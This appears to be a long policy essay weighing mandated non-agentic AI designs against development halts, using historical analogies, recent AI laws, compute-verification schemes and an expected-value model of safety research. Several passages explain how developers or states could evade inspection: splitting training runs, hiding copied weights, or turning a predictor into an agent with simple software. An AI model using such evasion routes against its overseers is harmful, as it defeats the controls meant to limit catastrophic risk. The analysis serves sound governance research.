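An earlier informal halt to nuclear testing failed. The United States, the Soviet Union and Britain all stopped in November 1958, but testing resumed in September 1961, and 1962 had 178 tests, the most of any year. *UN spotlights nuclear weapon states' refusal to ratify test ban treaty* (Lederer, 2026) reports that the United States and Russia both threatened in late 2025 to end the current halt and test again. By September 2026 the United States had not done so.

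### Whether a partial measure displaces a halt

The history of test bans suggests another objection to costly designs. If states adopt a partial measure, the public may worry less, and politicians can say they have dealt with the problem. A design mandate might then prevent a halt that states would otherwise have agreed to.

Fear of fallout was a large part of the pressure for a test ban. Researchers in Missouri had analysed 300,000 baby teeth to measure how much radioactive material children were absorbing. Worried parents had much less reason to protest against explosions deep under the Nevada desert, although some underground tests leaked. The three governments did not resume joint talks on a full ban until 1977, according to NTI, and in 1982 the United States announced that it would not continue them.

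IPPNW says that pressure for a complete end to testing continued after 1963. Kennedy saw a test ban as a first step towards nuclear disarmament. The strongest argument for the treaty is that the two sides had already tried and failed to agree on a full ban. If they had rejected the partial ban, there would probably have been no treaty in 1963, and more fallout. It is much harder to say whether public anger about that fallout would have led to a full ban in, say, 1970. The charge that the treaty delayed a full ban is therefore weak for 1963 but plausible for later years.

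A partial measure can be worth adopting even if it makes a halt less likely. Suppose a halt would remove 80% of the danger from AI, and has a 20% chance of happening without a design mandate. On average, this removes 16% of the danger. Now suppose a mandate would remove 30% of the danger but lower the chance of a halt later replacing it to 10%. On average, adopting the mandate removes 90% × 30% + 10% × 80%, or 35%, of the danger, so it is the better choice.

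With the same chances, a mandate that removed less than about 9% of the danger would do more harm than good. The objection is therefore strongest against measures that calm the public without making AI much safer, such as the rule that dangerous models must stay inside the laboratory, and weaker against a design that would prevent most disasters.

### Oil tankers

The rules on oil tankers show what can happen when governments require a design that owners have no commercial reason to want. After delivering its cargo, a tanker used to fill some of its empty tanks with seawater for ballast and wash out the others. About 0.4% of the cargo had stuck to the tanks and mixed with this water, which the captain then pumped into the sea. Mitchell (1995), in *International Regulation of Intentional Discharges of Oil into the Ocean*, puts these discharges at a million or more tons of oil a year.

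Governments tried two kinds of rule. One limited how much oil a tanker could discharge on each voyage to a fifteen-thousandth of its cargo capacity. A ship that carried 100,000 tons was allowed to discharge less than seven tons, compared with the usual 400, and the captain could choose how to meet the limit. The other rule required equipment. Depending on its age, a large tanker had to have separate tanks for ballast, machinery for washing its cargo tanks with crude oil, or both.

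*Regime Design Matters*, a 1994 article by the political scientist Ronald Mitchell, compares how well the two rules worked. Simmons and Steinberg reprint it, with his figures, in *International Law and International Relations* (2007). By the end of 1991, 94% of large tankers built before 1980 had the required equipment, as did 98% of those built later. Compliance with the discharge limit was much lower. Studies by the US National Academy of Sciences assumed that half the world's tankers were breaking it in 1981, and 15 to 20% in 1989.

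Fitting oil tankers with separate ballast tanks was more expensive than meeting the discharge limit by handling leftover oil carefully. The tanks added about $5 million to the price of a ship and $1,500 to the cost of each voyage, and gave the owner nothing in return. Careful handling could save $17,000 a voyage, but the saving went to whoever owned the cargo, so independent tanker owners had little reason to do it. In 1978 one analyst predicted that hardly anyone would comply with the requirement for separate tanks.

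Mitchell attributes the result mainly to how the rules were enforced. A tanker that made ten trips a year for 30 years had 300 chances to break the discharge limit, usually far from any witness. Its owner could break the equipment rule only once, when buying or refitting the ship, and would have needed help from a shipbuilder, an insurer and a classification society (a private body that certifies ships). A tanker without the right papers could not do business, and ports could detain it at a cost of several thousand dollars a day. By contrast, fewer than a third of the captains or owners caught breaking the discharge limit paid a fine, and the average fine never exceeded 7,000 dollars.

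Owners who installed separate tanks could also see that almost all their competitors were paying for them too, whereas owners who obeyed the discharge limit had to assume that many others were cheating. Defenders of costly AI safety designs hope a mandate would give AI companies the same assurance about their competitors.

In this case, a required design was harder to agree on than a limit on harm. Governments adopted the discharge limit unanimously in 1969. They adopted the requirement for separate tanks in 1973 by 30 votes to seven, and only after the United States had threatened to impose it on every tanker that entered an American port. Neither rule stopped shipping, so the case cannot show whether a required design is easier to agree on than a halt.

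Many shipping states voted for separate tanks mainly because they feared that the United States would otherwise insist on double hulls, which cost even more. A threatened halt might similarly make AI companies more willing to accept a design mandate. If they thought Congress was about to ban more advanced models, a rule that let them develop non-agentic ones would look much better. People who campaign for a halt may therefore help get a costly design adopted, even if they never get the halt.

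When the rules gave tanker owners a choice, they mostly took the cheaper method. Owners of large tankers built before 1980 could install either separate ballast tanks or machinery for washing with crude oil, which saved them money. They fitted the washing machinery on 89% of these ships and separate ballast tanks on only 36%. An AI law that accepted any of several safe designs would probably have a similar effect. If one of those designs were competitive, few companies would choose Scientist AI as their main product.

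Tanker owners were also giving up less than AI companies would. Supporters of separate tanks expected them to add 15% to the cost of carrying oil, though some oil companies estimated as much as 50%. Since almost all owners had to pay, they could try to pass the expense on to customers, who still needed oil. Nobody feared that a rival country would become permanently dominant by secretly running dirtier tankers. A government would have a much stronger reason to build forbidden AI agents, and could hide them more easily than a shipyard can hide a tanker without separate tanks.

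### California's condition for nuclear power

A rule that prescribes a safety condition can still act as a halt. In 1976, California's legislature barred approval of new nuclear power plants until the federal government approved a proven way to permanently dispose of their most radioactive waste. Engineers could propose any reactor, but none could go ahead until someone else solved the waste problem.

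Nobody has yet found a way to dispose of nuclear waste that meets the requirements of California's law on new reactors. In 1987, Congress chose Yucca Mountain in Nevada as the only site to study for permanent storage, but the federal government abandoned the project more than 20 years later. The Diablo Canyon plant opened in the 1980s because the law exempted reactors already under construction. California has not approved a new commercial reactor since.

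The legislature passed the law only days before Californians voted on Proposition 15, a much harsher measure. The proposition would have blocked new plants and gradually reduced the output of existing ones unless their owners met strict conditions on safety and liability. Voters rejected it by about two to one. The condition in the legislature's law looked milder, but it stopped new plants for decades.

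This supports the claim that a safety condition can be easier to pass than a halt. The comparison is imperfect because Proposition 15 threatened plants already supplying electricity, whereas the legislature's law affected only future ones. The law may also have taken some votes from Proposition 15, since opponents could point out that the legislature had already acted. If so, a partial measure displaced a stricter one, but the partial measure was strict enough to stop new plants by itself.

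American states may not regulate the radiation safety of nuclear plants, which is a federal responsibility. California's waste-disposal condition on new plants survived partly because the state could defend it on economic grounds instead. Plants with nowhere to put their waste might become unexpectedly expensive or have to shut down, and in 1983 the US Supreme Court accepted that this was California's concern and upheld the law.

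A law that requires proof of safety for advanced AI could follow the same course. Some legislators would vote for it because they expected companies to supply the proof soon, and others because they expected the companies to fail. If the companies failed, the law would halt development without a majority having voted for a halt. But California could get its electricity from other sources and had no military rival building reactors. A country that halted its AI industry this way would come under strong pressure to repeal the law, especially if other countries carried on.

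### What AI laws require

Legislators have so far imposed neither a costly design nor a general halt on AI companies. California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The largest must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, and a report when they release a new model. Developers must tell the state about serious safety incidents within 15 days, or warn the authorities within 24 hours if people are in imminent danger. A violation can bring a fine of up to $1 million.

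New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, has similar aims and a 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents. The version the legislature passed that June would also have forbidden developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is a voluntary way for companies to show that they comply with the AI Act. Companies that sign its safety chapter must decide in advance how much risk from their most advanced models is acceptable, assess each model against that standard, and take further precautions or withhold the model if the risk is too high. Most leading American developers signed, but Meta refused.

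None of these rules prescribes an architecture, so supporters of costly designs cannot count them as successful design mandates. The company in the drug maker's example could keep selling agents in California, New York and Europe if it did the required paperwork and managed the risks. The European code comes closest to requiring a halt, since a company might have to hold back a model that failed the company's own test. But a company that chooses its own standard is unlikely to choose one that would stop its business.

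The laws show that disclosure is easier to require than a safer design or a halt. They might also displace stronger measures by letting politicians say they have already regulated AI. By the earlier calculation, that would matter most if disclosure removed only a small part of the danger. But a government that learns more about dangerous incidents may become more willing to act on them.

### Proposals to stop and an order to withdraw

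Demands for a halt have attracted more public support than demands for a particular design. The Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute published in October 2025, calls for the conditional prohibition described earlier. Tens of thousands of people signed it within days. They included Bengio, the best-known advocate of a non-agentic design, who evidently does not see the two as alternatives. Aguirre, Tegmark and Bengio have also proposed permitting some kinds of AI and forbidding others, but these proposals are still mostly found in essays and academic papers.

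This doesn't mean that states would find a halt easier to adopt. Signing a statement takes a few seconds and commits no government to anything. A halt is also easier to explain than a rule about which systems count as agents, so it may win public support more easily than it becomes law.

In Congress, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act combines both approaches. It would outlaw superintelligence, pause advanced development, and ban systems with certain "precursor" traits. The ban on precursor traits works like a design rule because it would apply even to systems that are not superintelligent. A company that could build useful AI without those traits could stay in business once the pause ended.

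How well such a rule works depends on its list of traits. If the list is too broad, it forbids AI that people already use, and companies and their customers will fight it as hard as they would fight a halt. Reason magazine made this complaint in November 2026, arguing that the bill would criminalise today's AI. Developers can get around a list that is too narrow by building dangerous AI without the listed features.

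The bill has not become law. In November, one of its two sponsors, Representative Greg Casar, named a narrower ban as a priority for the next Congress. It would cover only recursive self-improvement, meaning AI that builds better AI. This fits the view that limited rules are easier to pass than a general halt, but the ban would still be a small halt, because it would forbid one activity without prescribing a safer method. Narrowing a halt can make it easier to accept, just as narrowing a design mandate can.

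On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls, which normally restrict sales to foreigners, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. The company restored them on 1 July. In October, an analysis on the legal website Lawfare argued that the government's recent actions amounted to a licensing system, even though the president's executive order that month had disclaimed any licensing requirement.

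The order to Anthropic supports premise 2 to some extent. Stopping is easier than prescribing when a government is in a hurry and has only one company to deal with. A government with power over a company could stop it within days under an existing law. To make Anthropic switch to a safer design, officials would first have had to decide what the design was, write a standard and learn how to test for it.

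But the order did not require the coordination that makes a general halt difficult. It applied to one company for 19 days, and no foreign government had to agree. It took away finished models but did not stop Anthropic from training new ones. If it had lasted for years, Anthropic's customers would have moved to its rivals, and the government would have had to decide whether to stop those companies too.

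### Polls that offer both options

Polls could help settle whether a mandate would be more popular than a halt, but only if pollsters asked the same people about both. The Future of Life Institute surveyed 2,000 American adults in the autumn of 2025 and reported that 64% thought superhuman AI should not be developed until it is proven safe and controllable, or should never be developed. The first answer sets a safety condition and the second is a permanent ban, so the combined figure shows that the public is cautious but not which of the two it prefers.

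Even the separate figures would leave some doubt, because a person who wants to wait until AI is proven safe may imagine a short delay for testing, as with a new drug. If nobody can supply the proof for 20 years, that person has in effect unknowingly chosen a halt, as some California legislators may have done in 1976.

A more useful poll would describe a specific design and what people would give up by accepting it. It might ask whether companies should be allowed to develop more advanced AI of any kind, should be allowed to develop only AI that answers questions and cannot act by itself, or should stop developing more advanced AI. It could then ask those who chose the second option what they would want if nobody could check whether companies complied. If most of them switched to a halt, the mandate's popularity would depend on inspectors being able to tell an agent from a system that only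 answers questions.

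## Whether a design mandate can be verified as well as a halt

Suppose two data centres each hold 20,000 AI chips. One is training an agent, and the other a system that only answers questions. They use about the same amount of electricity and bought their chips from the same manufacturer. An inspector enforcing a limit on chips only has to count them, but one enforcing a ban on agents has to find out what the chips are doing and, later, what customers do with the finished system.

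So the rule that is easier to agree on may be harder to enforce. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023), an early proposal for monitoring AI training, starts from this difficulty. Training a beneficial model takes the same hardware as training a harmful one, and the two differ at most in code and data.

### What an inspector would have to establish

A cap on computing power might forbid any company to own more than 10,000 advanced chips. To enforce it, inspectors need to know where the chips are, who owns them, and that nobody is hiding any. Scher and colleagues would combine supply-chain records, compulsory reporting, electricity use, surprise inspections, whistleblowers and intelligence. New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies make them. Older chips are harder to track because manufacturers had sold hundreds of thousands by 2023, and Shavit warned that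 governments might be unable to find some of them.

To verify a ban on large training runs, inspectors also need to know what the chips do over time. The same chips can train a new model, run an old one for customers, or simulate the climate. In Shavit's calculations, an Nvidia H100 chip performs 10¹⁵ operations a second. At that rate, 10,000 of them could finish a run of 10²⁴ operations, the limit in MIRI's draft treaty, in about 28 hours. A cheat could also split the run among several companies, so inspectors would have to add up the operations performed at each one.

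Verifying a rule that systems be non-agentic would require all of this, and inspectors would also have to learn whether the developers rewarded the model for what its actions achieved, and whether the finished model pursues goals anyway. They would then have to check that customers are using the model the inspectors examined, and that nobody has connected it to software that acts on its answers.

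| Rule | What inspectors must find out | Where the evidence is |
|---|---|---|
| Limit on chips | How many chips each party has | Factories, shipments, buildings, power use |
| Limit on training runs | What the chips computed, and for how long | Chip logs and training records |
| No agents | How developers trained the model, whether it has goals, how people use it | Training records, the model itself, every place where it runs |

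### Catching a forbidden training run

In Shavit's scheme, each chip's built-in software occasionally saves a copy of the weights in its memory, along with a short code that matches only that copy. The chip's owner keeps a record of every training run, including the data, the settings and intermediate versions of the model. Inspectors pick chips at random, check them for tampering, and ask the owner for the record of the training run that produced each saved copy. If the record is accurate, repeating the training it describes should produce those weights. Inventing a false record that leads to the same weights would probably be very difficult.

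The random checks work well for large runs. Suppose a company with 100,000 chips secretly uses 314 of them for a year to train a model with 10²⁵ operations. Each chip saves a copy of its weights about every ten days, so inspectors who examine one of the 314 have a 95% chance of finding incriminating weights from the past month. If they pick a chip at random from all 100,000, the chance *q* that it exposes the company is about 0.3%. The chance that *n* inspections all miss is (1 − *q*)ⁿ, which falls to 10% after 771 inspections.

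A run of about 10²⁶ operations would occupy about 4,000 chips and require 60 inspections a year. A run of 10²⁴ would occupy only 32 chips, and by the same formula would require about 7,600 inspections a year. Shavit estimated that 232 inspectors could police runs of 10²⁵ operations among ten million chips worldwide, compared with the 280 inspectors the International Atomic Energy Agency employed in 2021. Enforcing MIRI's lower limit this way would take about ten times as many inspectors as Shavit estimated.

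The training records would also help to enforce some design rules. Inspectors could use them to see what share of the training was reinforcement learning, in which a model tries things and is rewarded for good results. If inspectors could reliably enforce a limit on training runs, they could therefore enforce a rule against heavy use of reinforcement learning with much the same equipment, though companies would have to reveal more about their methods. But the scheme does not cover small training runs, including those that modify an existing large model, so a developer could train a permitted predictor under inspection and add the agentic training later on a few chips.

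None of this was ready to use in 2023. Repeating a whole training run costs as much as the original, and the results vary slightly from machine to machine. There was also no easy way to tell whether a chip was training a neural network or doing other heavy computing, so Shavit accepted that some chips would have to be exempt at first.

Later studies are hopeful about what states could eventually verify, but they describe similar gaps. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that many of the ideal technical solutions are not yet feasible, though physical inspection of data centres can often replace them. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) draws on 18 expert interviews and sets out six layers of verification. It finds that researchers have suggested many mechanisms but have not made clear how to combine them so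 that they cover one another's weak points, and have hardly examined many of the practical details. Remote attestation, by which a chip proves to a distant inspector what it is running, was still at an early stage according to Scher and colleagues (2025).

For now, inspectors would have to rely mainly on visiting data centres in person. That favours a cap, because they can see chips on a visit but not a training method.

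### Turning a non-agentic system into part of an agent

Suppose the drug maker uses a non-agentic system to estimate the probability that each of 500 molecules will block its protein. A chemist reads the list and orders samples of the most promising. The company then replaces the chemist with a simple program that orders the highest-rated molecule, adds the test result to the system's input, and queries it again. The system still only gives probabilities, but together the system and the program choose actions to reach a goal, which makes them an agent.

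Nobody has changed the model's weights, so inspectors who examine the model and its training records will find nothing wrong. The evidence is in the program, which could run on an ordinary office computer. If the developer keeps the weights on its own servers, it can look for customers whose questions seem to come from such a program. That would not stop the developer or a government with its own copy. People can copy weights without leaving a trace, as Shavit points out, and can use models on hardware his scheme does not monitor.

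A predictor connected to a program would probably be a worse agent than a model trained to act. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) compares two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that were about equally good at predicting text after the first stage of training. GPT-4o scored 127 on a measure of general capability and o3 scored 149, and much of the difference came from reinforcement learning. This evidence is indirect, since neither model resembles Scientist AI and the scores do not measure agency alone. But it suggests that a state that wanted a first-rate agent would have to do more training, which takes time and chips.

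Breakout from a design mandate could therefore have two stages. Connecting the predictor to software might take days, and further training might take weeks or months. The first stage matters more as the permitted predictors become more capable, so if the mandate lets them improve every year, even a crude agent built from one will become more dangerous.

In the earlier example of a state tempted to cheat, inspectors had a 10% chance of discovering a violation in any month, and needed a 27% chance of catching it in time. If the state could have a dangerous agent within a week, their chance of catching it in time would be about 2%. To reach 27%, they would have to discover about three quarters of violations within a month. Even inspectors who sampled chips every month could easily arrive after the agent had done its work.

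A mandate adopted now would also have to deal with the agents that companies already sell. A company could withdraw its agent from the market but keep a copy of the weights on a few discs. Under a halt that allowed existing AI, inspectors would have no reason to look for those discs.

### What counts as a violation

The drug maker's program also shows how hard the rule is to write. The program is legal if the law forbids developers to reward a model for the results of its actions, but illegal if the law requires a person to approve every action. In the second case, the company can hire someone to click "approve" 500 times an hour, and inspectors would have to judge whether that person was really making decisions.

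A definition broad enough to cover every such arrangement would also cover harmless ones. For example, a greenhouse whose windows close when a model forecasts rain would count as an agent. Legislators could exempt weak models, and the simplest test of weakness is how much compute was used in training. The design rule would then depend on a threshold much like the one in a compute cap.

Vague definitions also make it harder to respond to cheating. Suppose inspectors find 200 forbidden connections a year, and 199 of them were made by careless companies. Other states cannot impose sanctions over every one, and a government that wanted to build an agent could claim its project was another mistake. A training run a hundred times larger than the limit is much harder to explain as an accident.

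### Caps that weaken as methods improve

A cap is easier to check when it begins, but it protects less each year because researchers keep finding ways to train equally capable models with less computing. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* collects three estimates of the rate. They imply that the computing needed for a given capability level halves every six to eight months, which is consistent with MIRI's figure of a threefold fall each year.

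MIRI's draft treaty would let people keep up to 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside monitored buildings. At the speed Shavit gives, these chips would take about two years of continuous use to perform 10²⁴ operations. After three years of threefold annual improvements, 16 chips could do what 432 can do today. To keep the same level of protection, states would have to lower the limit to less than one chip. Scher and colleagues warn that home computers would eventually become dangerous too, and they consider monitoring them morally undesirable even if feasible.

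Efficiency might improve more slowly under a cap. Some methods help large training runs much more than small ones, so part of the apparent progress comes from companies using more computing. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a study in which efficiency rose 21,400-fold between 2017 and 2025 as training runs grew, but only 155-fold for runs held at 10¹⁸ operations. Efficiency doubled about every seven months as runs grew and every 13 months at the fixed size. At the slower rate, a model that takes 10²⁷ operations today would come within the 10²⁴ limit after almost 11 years, rather than a little under six.

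Nearly all of the 155-fold gain also came from adopting the transformer, the architecture behind modern language models. MIT FutureTech's summary of its study, *linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in ai*, reports that most of the innovations tested had small effects. Forethought concludes that a hard cap would work better than MIRI assumes and would depend less on a research ban.

That may be too optimistic. Runs of 10¹⁸ operations are a million times smaller than the treaty's limit, and larger runs may have benefited from methods that did little in runs this small. Davidson (2026) raises the same issue in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, which is about whether AI could improve itself rapidly without more computing. He guesses that companies measure their progress every few months, so their figures include little of the gain that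 comes from larger runs. If so, holding computing constant would slow progress only slightly.

### What OpenAI's loss figures show

In November 2026, OpenAI published evidence from pretraining loss that its models had begun to improve much faster. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text before any reinforcement learning. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) analysed the figures for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. The figures cover 13 models tested on OpenAI's own code. On a logarithmic scale, loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

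The trend plots loss against release date without separating better methods from larger training runs, so it does not show that caps on computing have begun to erode seven times as fast. Suppose a company trains one model with 10²⁶ operations in January and another with 10²⁷ in October, using the same method. A cap at 10²⁶ would have prevented the entire drop in loss. If the company instead used 10²⁶ operations both times and improved its method, the cap would have prevented none of it.

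In *gw's Shortform*, the commenter gw (2026) thinks the change mostly reflects a delay. On this account, OpenAI failed to enlarge its pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied the accumulated research all at once. The slow rate before 2026 fits this explanation. According to Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026), GPT-5.2's loss was little better than that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier, because the company's progress in that period came almost entirely from later stages of training. Comparison with such a flat period makes the recent change look especially steep.

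The same article quotes a METR employee, speaking personally, who thinks efficiency gains are a very large part of the recent acceleration in AI research. It also reports the philosopher Toby Ord's worry that the shape of the graph comes from how OpenAI measured loss, though the article's author doubts this. To learn how fast a cap would weaken, states would need to know how much computing power a company needed to reach the same loss at the start and end of the year.

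States could avoid part of the problem by limiting loss instead of compute. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), proposes loss as a shared measure for safety standards. Companies would agree not to train models past each limit until they could understand and monitor them well enough. A more efficient training method would then bring a company to the limit sooner, but not past it.

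But a cap on loss would also miss some gains in capability. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, points out that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied 19 models whose weights are public and found that, among models with equal loss, capability still rose by 6.9 points a year, about half the rate for the best public models. If the leading companies' models behave the same way, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Companies might also make their loss look worse than it is. For example, a model that never produces the letter Z would have infinite loss on ordinary text, however capable it was.

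A cap on loss could also make AI more agentic. Lorica reports that Anthropic worries companies would respond by relying more on reinforcement learning. States that adopted a cap might also need a design rule to stop companies from shifting effort to the kind of training that a mandate for non-agentic systems would forbid.

### How MIRI's draft treaty controls research

Scher and colleagues conclude that limiting computing without limiting research would not be enough. Their proposed treaty would begin with the United States and China, which would sit on its executive council and could each verify compliance independently. Its members would find existing chips, move large groups of them into monitored buildings, and check whether they were running old models or training new ones. The treaty would also prohibit research that leads towards superintelligence or makes violations harder to detect,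 but it would exempt narrow applications such as self-driving cars.

The research ban is meant to prevent sudden gains in efficiency as well as steady ones. The transformer reduced the computing needed by a factor of about seven, equal to two years of normal progress, and another such discovery could make the limits obsolete with little warning. Researchers might also find an approach to AI that needs far fewer chips.

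Although such research needs no conspicuous data centre, Scher and colleagues think states could monitor it because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to contribute. Governments would interview these people, protect whistleblowers and gather intelligence. The list of approved methods for training runs above 10²² operations would also help, because using an unlisted method in such a run would be evidence of secret research.

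Much useful research could happen below that size. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (Patel and Han, 2026) compared public training methods and text datasets from 2019 to 2025 in experiments of at most 10¹⁹ operations. Better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. One H100 could perform 10¹⁹ operations in less than three hours, so inspectors might never notice such work. A ban limited to new algorithms would also not cover data, the larger source of improvement. However, Patel and Han suggest that selecting data carefully may matter less for large models, and researchers confined to small experiments might overlook methods that help only large ones.

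These controls make a halt harder to verify than it would be if inspectors only had to count chips, so the low verification cost used for a halt in the earlier threshold model should be higher. Inspectors would have to study training methods under either a halt or a design mandate, but their job would be easier under a halt because they could approve a few old methods and reject everything else. Under a mandate, companies would keep submitting new methods, and inspectors would have to judge whether the resulting systems were agents.

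A halt also becomes harder to verify if it starts late. Scher and colleagues argue that once somebody has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe in ordinary use or do much of the work of AI research, inspectors would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, which would be more intrusive. The halt would then lose much of its advantage over a mandate.

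Even an early halt would leave some risk of a rapid breakout, because states would keep their chips to run existing AI. Scher and colleagues estimate that if states dismantled both the chips and the industry that makes them, a country that cheated might need a decade or more to rebuild. They chose the milder rule so that people could keep the benefits of today's models, and they rely on inspections and the threat of sanctions or stronger action to prevent cheating.

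### Proofs and secure chips

Better technology could make designs easier to check. If every permitted model came with a mathematical proof that it met a safety standard, a computer could check the proof without anyone trusting the company. Governments would still have to agree that the proof used a good enough definition of harm and a realistic model of the world, but they might settle that once for each kind of system. Inspectors would then mainly have to confirm that data centres were running the models that had proofs. The closest result so far, the 2026 proof about Scientist AI, cannot yet certify a finished product.

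Secure chips might be able to confirm which model is running. Shavit gives two examples of companies restricting how customers use hardware they have bought. Apple's devices use digital signatures to run only approved programs, and Nvidia used built-in software to limit cryptocurrency mining on its graphics chips. An AI chip could similarly be built to run only models with an approved signature.

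A government would be a much more capable attacker than a phone owner or a cryptocurrency miner. Security experts generally believe that someone with unlimited access to a chip can defeat its protections. Shavit therefore relies on inspectors to notice the physical damage that most attacks would cause. Cryptographers can also prove, without relying on secure chips, that a neural network has produced its answers correctly, but in 2023 these techniques were far too inefficient for training the most advanced models.

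Even a tamper-proof chip would control only the models that ran on it. Inspectors would still have to find the older, unprotected chips, so they would begin with the same search that a cap requires. After that, secure chips could save them a great deal of work, since they would not need to study each company's training methods. But the drug maker's program could still order molecules, because it runs on an ordinary computer and the model behind it has a valid signature. To prevent that, the chip would have to limit how many answers the model gave, which would also slow down the chemists.

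## What the dispute implies for the value of research into costly methods

If inspectors cannot tell an agent from a predictor, states will rarely require predictors, and a researcher who spends five years on Scientist AI may build something that hardly anyone uses. They could instead spend those years making ordinary agents slightly safer, with methods that most companies would accept. To choose between the two, the researcher has to estimate how often developers would use each method and how much difference it would make when used.

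### Adding up the situations

The value of research into a design can be written as

*V* = *r* × Σ *pᵢuᵢdᵢ*

Here *pᵢ* is the probability of situation *i*, *uᵢ* is the chance that developers use the design in that situation, and *dᵢ* is how much the design cuts the risk of catastrophe compared with the fallback. The sign Σ means adding up the results for all situations, and *r* is the chance that research produces the design.

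The objection to costly designs is mostly that *d* is small where the fallback is a halt.

The figures in this table are invented, and they leave out *r*, so they compare methods that researchers have already finished. The costly design might be a non-agentic system sold as a company's main product, and the cheap method might be a better filter for existing agents. Developers use the cheap method 80% of the time in every situation, and it cuts the risk by 5 percentage points, or by 1 point where states could halt.

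| Situation | Probability | Costly design used | Cut in risk | Value of costly design | Value of cheap method |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| No coordination | 0.60 | 0.02 | 0.30 | 0.0036 | 0.0240 |
| A company has a usable lead | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.25 | 0.0075 | 0.0080 |
| Only a mandate is possible | 0.12 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.0216 | 0.0048 |
| A halt is possible | 0.08 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.0028 | 0.0006 |
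| Total | 1.00 | | | 0.0355 | 0.0374 |

The costly design would lower the overall risk by about 3.6 percentage points and the cheap method by about 3.7. About three fifths of the costly design's value comes from the 12% of futures in which states can agree on a mandate but not a halt, while almost two thirds of the cheap method's value comes from futures with no coordination, where it helps only a little but most developers use it.

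### How the totals change

In the table, a halt removes most of the danger by itself, so the costly design adds only 5 points. If halts are temporary, because treaties collapse or become harder to enforce, the design matters a great deal when one ends. Suppose it then cuts the risk by 25 points and the cheap method cuts it by 5. This changes only the last row, but it raises the costly design's total to about 0.047 and the cheap method's to about 0.040, which moves the costly design ahead.

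Now suppose that halts last and that premise 2 is entirely correct, so any states that could impose a mandate would impose a halt instead. The 12% of futures in the third row then move to the fourth. The costly design's value falls by half, to about 0.018, because the futures in which it did the most good no longer occur. The cheap method's value falls only to about 0.034.

The two assumptions can also be combined:

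| | Some states can only impose a mandate | Those states could all halt |
|---|---:|---:|
| Halts last | 0.036 costly, 0.037 cheap | 0.018 costly, 0.034 cheap |
| Halts are temporary | 0.047 costly, 0.040 cheap | 0.046 costly, 0.040 cheap |

If halts are temporary, it hardly matters whether a mandate is easier to agree on. States that halt will need the design later, and states that cannot halt will need it at once. On these figures, someone deciding whether to work on a costly design should worry more about how long a halt would last than about which rule is easier to pass. (This assumes that the design is ready when the halt ends, and that its existence does not tempt states to replace a lasting halt with a leakier mandate, in which case the cut in the last row could be negative.)

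Small changes in the political forecast also matter. If halts last, raising the chance of a mandate-only future from 12% to 14%, and lowering the chance of no coordination by the same amount, brings the costly design to 0.039. The figure for the cheap method doesn't change, because developers use it equally often in both situations. Nobody can forecast international politics to within two percentage points, so a calculation like this cannot settle which method is better, and is more useful for identifying which beliefs the choice depends on.

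### What one more team adds

The totals compare a world with the finished design to a world without it. A funder with money for one more team needs to know the marginal value, which is how much that team would change. A team can raise *r*, the chance that the design gets finished, or lower the safety cost so that more developers use the design.

Suppose several hundred people already work on the cheap method and have a 90% chance of finishing it. Ten more researchers would raise the chance to 90.5%, which is worth 0.005 × 0.0374, or about 0.0002. Suppose also that a few dozen people work on the costly design, and that ten more would raise its chance from 10% to 12%, which is worth 0.02 × 0.0355, or about 0.0007. The ten researchers would then do almost four times as much good on the costly design, although the finished methods are worth about the same.

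Even if the objection were right and the costly design's total were only 0.018, ten more people would still do about twice as much good working on that design as on the cheap method. A funder could therefore accept premise 2, accept that halts last, and still support the research, provided few others supported it. But if the design were so difficult that ten more people raised its chance of success only from 0.1% to 0.2%, they would do about five times as much good on the cheap method.

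The guaranteed safe designs were neglected when the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a government funder of ambitious research, began a programme on them. Dalrymple (2024) wrote in *Safeguarded AI*, the programme's original plan, that very little research was going into quantitative safety guarantees, even by the standards of AI safety. He attributed this to a common belief that such guarantees were impossible, or would take too long and be worth too little compared with using the most advanced models directly. This neglect makes each extra researcher more valuable if the sceptics are wrong, but it may just mean that many people have looked at the idea and concluded that *r* is tiny.

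Scientist AI has become much less neglected. LawZero opened in June 2025 with 15 researchers and nearly $30 million, according to Campus Technology's *New Nonprofit to Work Toward Safer, Truthful AI* (2025). SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that Bengio expected the money to last about 18 months. LawZero's staff and funding have grown a great deal since then, so the next million dollars will probably buy less progress than the first million did.

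Computing power may be an exception. Researchers need a large training run to find out whether the methods behind Scientist AI still work at the size of a leading model. In July 2026 the chipmaker NVIDIA donated computing resources, which LawZero (2026) called essential for training and evaluating core components at scale. A donation that allows a decisive experiment can be worth more than earlier money spent preparing for it, even if the field is more crowded by then.

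A team can also add value by making the design less costly, as Christiano recommends. If research raised the design's use among uncoordinated developers from 2% to 10%, its total in the first table would rise from 0.036 to 0.050. That gain is bigger than the one from assuming that halts are temporary.

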